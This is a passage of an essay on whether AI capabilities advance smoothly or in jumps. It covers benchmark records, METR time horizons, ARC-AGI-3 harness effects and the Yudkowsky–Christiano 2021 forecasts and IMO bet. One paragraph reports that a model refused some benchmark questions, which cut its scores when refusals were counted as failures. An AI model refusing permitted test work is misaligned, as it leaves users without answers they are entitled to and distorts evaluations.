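Comparing each record with other records is more informative. Between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, four models raised the best score by an average of about one point each. Then o1-mini raised it by 6.6 points, and the full o1 raised it by another 6.0 three months later. The next eleven records, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, added an average of 1.8 points, and none added more than 3.2. The two o1 models clearly stand out. Together they raised the best score by 12.7 points in the six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, putting it 3.7 years ahead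 of the slow trend from GPT-4.

These jumps stand out less if the index is noisy. GPT-4's June 2023 version scores 4.3 points lower than its March version, so a difference of a few points doesn't always mean much. Globaia notes that Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can move old scores by a few points. But two consecutive records of about six points each are hard to explain as noise, because later models continued to improve from the higher level.

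#### A jump or a faster rate

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether recent progress contained a break. The researchers took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test.

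On three of the measures, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This is consistent with AI Impacts' historical data, in which jumps were associated with faster growth.

But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted any one measure nearly as well. The data so far show that progress sped up, but don't firmly establish that it jumped. As with the *Great Eastern*, fitting a curve that bends upwards can remove most of the discontinuity.

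Another analysis by Epoch AI found that the index began growing 90% faster in April 2024. The first reasoning models came out five months later, so if that date is right they can't have started the acceleration. The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in the length of tasks that AI can do, starting in October 2024. Epoch AI says only that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. In those months developers were also using more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed, and more computing power for each answer, so reasoning models weren't the only change.

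The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Its data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break. Epoch AI also suggests that developers had not trained models for such conditions. The three measures that sped up rely mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

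The question came up again in November 2026, when Fable 5.2 took the lead and Globaia asked whether its rise was a one-off or the start of faster progress. Gemini 4 Carbon, in second place, scored 169.8 according to thezvi, 3.6 points behind Fable 5.2. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning models improve by 14 points a year, so the lead equals about three months of progress and was not a large jump.

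There is better evidence that progress has sped up. From GPT-5.5 Pro in April to Fable 5.2 in November, the best score rose at a rate of about 20 points a year. This agrees with METR's finding that Anthropic's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for these doubts, METR thought the true speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

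### The length of tasks AI can do

METR measures an AI model by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. The figures below are METR's, though it later lowered some recent estimates by up to a fifth.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | Months per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
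| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 5.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 3.4 |

The horizon has grown faster since early 2025, but no single leap has been comparable to its total growth. If the horizon doubles every four months, a jump equal to ten years of progress would take it from one hour to more than 100,000 years.

The same growth in the horizon can also represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a constant rate as they get longer for people. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes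 to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This could have produced a false jump, because a steadily improving model would pass quickly through the range where extra length makes little difference. AI systems went through that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so steady improvement should have made the horizon grow quickly in those years and more slowly afterwards, but it grew faster afterwards. If Fithian is right, the underlying improvement has sped up even more than it appears from METR's horizons.

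By the spring of 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, and METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. In November it published a new set of tasks, which would take people far longer, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models that appear to stop improving at the limit of an old test and then leap forward on a new one may have been improving steadily throughout.

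### Hacking and unfamiliar games

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found a similar pattern in hacking. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) estimated that the hacking tasks AI could complete without help had grown from under ten minutes long in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling in length about every eight months. In 2025 a model also completed one of the institute's expert-level tasks for the first time. Steady growth in task length would eventually produce such a first success, so it isn't by itself evidence of a jump. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) found that newer models were above the earlier trend, but a few models aren't enough to tell whether this was a jump or faster growth.

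Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose far more quickly. In this test, a model has to play simple games and work out the rules without instructions. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported the first three scores below, and thezvi reported the fourth.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
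| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 1.3 |

Astra was about three months ahead of a straight-line trend. But a percentage can't keep rising in a straight line, because it can't go above 100. Log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the score to the remaining percentage, account for this limit. On that scale, Astra was close to the trend set by the two earlier scores, but Fable 5.2 was well below it, since the trend would have reached about 95% or more by November. With so few points, another scale could easily give a different result. The scores do show that AI can go from near zero to most of the way to a perfect score in eight months without any single model making an extraordinary leap.

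Changing the test software affected scores more than any change of model after July. All the scores in the table come from ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that presents the game to a model and carries out its moves. On the day Astra scored 62.7%, ARC Prize also tested it with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing long tasks, and it scored 99.9%. (thezvi later gave 98.6%.) That 37-point difference is larger than Astra's lead over Opus 5. Comparing Opus 5 on the standard harness with Astra on the other would show a rise from 30% to nearly 100% in six weeks, with about half of it due to the change of harness.

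Whether such a rise is an illusion depends on the question. Comparing models requires keeping the harness the same, but when we predict what users will be able to do, better software around a model also counts as progress, and that software can improve suddenly.

Scoring rules can matter just as much. Claude Fable 5 refused some test questions, and Opus 4.8 answered them instead. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the two models together ranked at or near the top, but that Fable 5 dropped significantly when evaluators counted refusals as failures or measured the models separately. A graph of the best scores could therefore show either an advance or a setback in the same month, depending on how its makers treated refusals.

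### Tests and ordinary work

Nearly all of these trends come from tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement, and AI did much worse on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised.

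A smooth trend in programming is therefore weak evidence about how judgement will improve. Judgement might improve slowly, or stay poor for years and then improve quickly once developers find a way to train it. If choosing research directions is what currently limits AI's contribution to AI research, a late improvement in that skill could matter more than all the earlier gains in programming.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that the popular trends also exaggerate what AI can do at work. He uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, and finds that the tasks AI can complete there are much shorter than forecasts based on METR's tests imply. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

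Naam's evidence is about work that people want done, so it is more relevant to economic effects than a test of well-defined problems. But it covers only a few months and includes little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Staff may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. His figures mainly concern how fast AI is improving, and slow growth at work could still come before a jump. They are evidence against the view that scores on METR's tests translate directly into finished work.

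## What the two sides predicted in 2021

In hindsight, it's easy to fit a smooth curve to the data or to pick out a jump. So in late 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano looked for forecasts on which they disagreed, to test whose view better predicted later events.

### Looking for a bet

Christiano offered to bet on anything in AI, science or technology, and let Yudkowsky pick the subject. Yudkowsky had said that AlphaGo and GPT-3 surprised people with gradualist views, but Christiano had found neither very surprising. He argued that nobody could tell who had been surprised unless both of them gave probabilities beforehand.

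Yudkowsky's view implies little about the years before AGI. He summed it up as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and Christiano's as smooth growth that eventually ends the world smoothly. Both would forecast the next few years by extending current trends, so they would often give the same answer. Christiano replied that if they agreed about the next five years, Yudkowsky couldn't later cite those years as evidence for his view.

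Christiano was happy to forecast revenue, jobs or test scores, while Yudkowsky cared more about milestones, such as GPT-3 becoming useful without retraining, which he said were hard to define in advance. Christiano guessed, for example, that machine translation was worth about $100 million a year and that its value would come closer to doubling each year than to growing tenfold. Yudkowsky thought the number of users might jump, but he was much less sure that anyone could charge high prices.

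Yudkowsky then listed events that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. Three are in the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022): ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling in four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought people would have faced the main dangers of AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on a model.

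Christiano was willing to bet on growth, and gave a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky would win if the end of the world looked too close for four such years to happen, for instance if growth went from under 10% one year to 50% the next.

Even good bets would have given little evidence about who was the better forecaster unless there were many of them. Suppose Christiano gives a 4% chance to each of eight unrelated events and Yudkowsky gives each 12%. If none happens, the odds that Christiano is the better forecaster double. If exactly one happens, the odds shift in Yudkowsky's favor by a factor of about 1.6.

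### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021 Yudkowsky thought he had found a counterexample to Christiano's view in EfficientZero, an AI system that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on at least 200 million frames, though it seemed to reach higher scores. In the conversation that Christiano and colleagues published, Yudkowsky said the result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view as applied to modern-day AI".

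Christiano wanted to know how many frames the older method would need to match the new one. The writer Gwern estimated that a more efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many. Christiano suspected the true figure was higher, but he didn't think a fourfold gain was very surprising. He guessed that the best methods had improved about fourfold in one recent year and twofold in the next, so another fourfold gain was not far from the trend.

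He also doubted that many people had been trying. DeepMind had not focused on such short training runs, and the previous record belonged to SPR, a method from a much smaller academic group. SPR was better than MuZero at learning to predict what would happen in a game, while MuZero was better at planning moves. EfficientZero combined these strengths. Christiano thought academics would have expected this to work, but MuZero's planning was hard to reproduce and few had made the effort.

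He said he would have been more surprised if DeepMind had worked hard on the same problem and failed. In that case, he might have given a similar-sized project only a 10% to 20% chance of a big improvement. He would also have been surprised if the paper had turned out to be crucial for robotics, where large, well-funded teams were already working.

Yudkowsky answered that if researchers can neglect a promising area for two years and then make a large leap, the same could happen in the area that leads to AGI. Christiano thought this unlikely because learning Atari in two hours has almost no economic value. He expected any field close to transforming the world to be at least a thousand times less neglected.

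EfficientZero is therefore weak evidence against a claim about crowded fields. But the exchange shows that people who hold the gradual view can easily explain away a jump by deciding afterwards that the field wasn't crowded. Christiano accepted that a fair test needs figures for how crowded a field is and how important the result is.

Go is a stronger example of a jump. In September 2021 Christiano estimated how far DeepMind's self-taught successor to AlphaGo was ahead of the earlier trend. DeepMind rated it about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, and programs had been gaining around 200 points a year, so it represented 16 years of progress in five, putting it 11 years ahead. After allowing for extra hardware and for ratings that exaggerate gains from self-play, he settled on about ten years, which is roughly AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. He still thought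 the jump fitted his view of neglected fields.

#### The evidence Yudkowsky counted for Christiano

Yudkowsky also noted evidence against his own view. On 19 October he had posted a link that struck him as "an iota of evidence for Paul over Eliezer". After the EfficientZero exchange, he argued that if people shouldn't learn much from that result, they also shouldn't learn much from most of a graph he had posted earlier as possible support for Christiano.

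Yudkowsky was right to ask for the same standard both ways. If a jump on an obscure test is weak evidence about AGI, so is smooth progress on one. Christiano replied that ordinary results also have to count, because people notice the rare paper that beats a record by a wide margin and forget the many that improve on it modestly. If Christiano expected one result in ten to be a big jump and Yudkowsky expected one in five, six ordinary results would cancel out the evidence from one jump.

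### The forecasts for the mathematics olympiad

The two sides eventually found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Contestants get six problems worth seven points each over two days, with four and a half hours each day. About 8% of contestants win gold.

Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving software lacked just one key technique. He said he wouldn't be surprised by shocking headlines about it in 2023 and a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Christiano at first put the chance of a gold medal by 2024 at around 1%. He raised his estimates after looking at past contests and finding that four solved problems were enough for gold more often than he had thought. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave about 8% for 2025, and Yudkowsky's estimate was twice that.

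| Forecast for the 2022 to 2025 olympiads | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI reaches gold-medal standard | 8% | 16% |
| An AI solves the hardest problem | 4% | no forecast |

Christiano usually used "hardest problem" to mean problem 6, but he made exceptions for certain combinations of subjects. Yudkowsky said "at least 16%", but Christiano later treated this as exactly 16%.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano gave more precise terms for the bet in a comment on Manifold's prediction market about it, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Developers had to finish the AI before the contest and couldn't adjust it after seeing the problems. The AI had to keep to the students' time limits, and only complete solutions counted. It could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It could make many attempts, as long as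 the AI itself chose which one to submit.

Christiano and Yudkowsky had been less clear about the deadline, though the difference turned out not to matter. Christiano had in mind an AI built before the July 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025.

#### The results of July 2025

Google's Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that their system had reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming its score of 35 out of 42. OpenAI claimed the same score for an experimental language model in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025). It had three former medallists grade each proof independently, and they agreed on the scores. Both systems solved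 the first five problems but not the sixth, and 35 was the minimum score for gold.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned that results like these depend heavily on the conditions. He noted that students would also do much better if their team leader gave them hints, let them work together, or submitted only the best of six answers. Google had given its system general advice about olympiad problems and good solutions to earlier ones. Tao's warning matters for comparisons between AI and students, but Christiano's terms allowed an AI to make many attempts and choose between them.

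*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome of the bet "not super clear cut", because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem. He was right about that problem, but the result favoured Yudkowsky on Christiano's separate forecast for gold. A reader of Christiano's post later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result.

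### How much the medal counts

The likelihood ratio compares how probable each forecaster thought the outcome was:

gold medal: 16% ÷ 8% = 2

no gold medal: 92% ÷ 84% = 1.1

The first ratio favours Yudkowsky, and the second would have favoured Christiano. If the forecasts fully represented the two views, someone who had given Yudkowsky a 30% chance of being the better guide should raise it to 46%.

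Christiano and Yudkowsky had each spent perhaps a few hours on the question, and neither had worked on proving theorems. One commenter suggested updating by a factor of 1.05 instead of 2, which would raise a probability of 30% only to 31%. Christiano largely agreed, and said it would be reasonable not to update much either way. Yudkowsky had also picked this bet from many possible subjects because their estimates differed sharply.

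Christiano nevertheless wrote in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. He expected to change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some years without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened.

In the same post, he said the question had little to do with whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving. The field also had almost no earlier trend to extend. A gold medal could therefore show that he had underestimated AI in mathematics without showing that progress had been discontinuous.

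#### A wrong date or a jump

Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates how hard olympiad problems are. His ratings for the five problems that the AI systems solved in 2025 range from 5 to 25. If the hardest problem that AI could reliably solve was rated 5 in 2021, and this rose by five points a year, AI would reach 25 in 2025 without any jump. A forecaster who expected 2.5 points a year would have predicted 2029, four years too late, even though progress was steady. The medal would also have come in 2025 if AI had stayed at 5 for years and then jumped to 25 that summer.

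Progress came in several intermediate steps. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* reported a silver-medal result in 2024. Willison notes that people had to translate those problems into formal language, and that the system took up to three days on some of them. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) says that the 2024 system had solved a problem rated 40, and that a Google language model had solved one rated 30 by May 2025. The five problems solved in July were all easier than both. The sixth, rated 50, was so hard that failing to solve it rules out only extremely rapid progress.

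The mix of problems was lucky for AI, because only one other olympiad since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or below. Epoch AI thinks the main advance was in reliability, since the systems had a single submission and made no logical errors in any of the five proofs. A modest gain in reliability can take an AI from narrowly missing gold to winning it.

The best evidence for a jump is how quickly general language models caught up. No model did well on the American national olympiad when it was held in March 2025, and OpenAI's result in July surprised many of its own researchers. But Google, OpenAI and the smaller company Harmonic all solved the same five problems, using somewhat different methods. The rapid progress therefore didn't come from a secret that put one project far ahead of the rest.

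### Later views of the debate

Before the results, Christiano wrote on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He thought his forecast was low partly because his own experience of competing had led him to overestimate how hard the problems were. He had expected any gold to come from an AI good at mechanical problems, such as geometry, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics. The problem that neither model solved in 2025 was a hard one in combinatorics.

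Many other forecasts were less accurate. In July 2021, the median forecast quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* was that an AI would win a gold medal in 2043. A year later, the median was 2029. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's olympiad work, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30% on a much easier mathematics test by July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic.

One reader commented on Christiano's post that they had lost track of what the disagreement was about. They suggested that people had confused the belief that powerful AI will arrive late with the belief that it will arrive smoothly, because Christiano seemed to hold both. The olympiad result is evidence mainly against a late arrival.

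Christiano's 2021 forecast for Codex, OpenAI's programming model, also seems to have been too low. If its income had started at $10 million a year in 2021 and doubled annually, it would have reached $320 million in 2026. Anthropic announced in late 2025 that Claude Code, a competing coding agent, had reached a run rate of $1 billion, about three times as much. Although this is a different company's product, it suggests that the AI programming business grew much faster than Christiano expected. Yudkowsky had chosen programming as a likely place for a big jump in income, so this somewhat supports his view, although several years of very fast growth can still be continuous.
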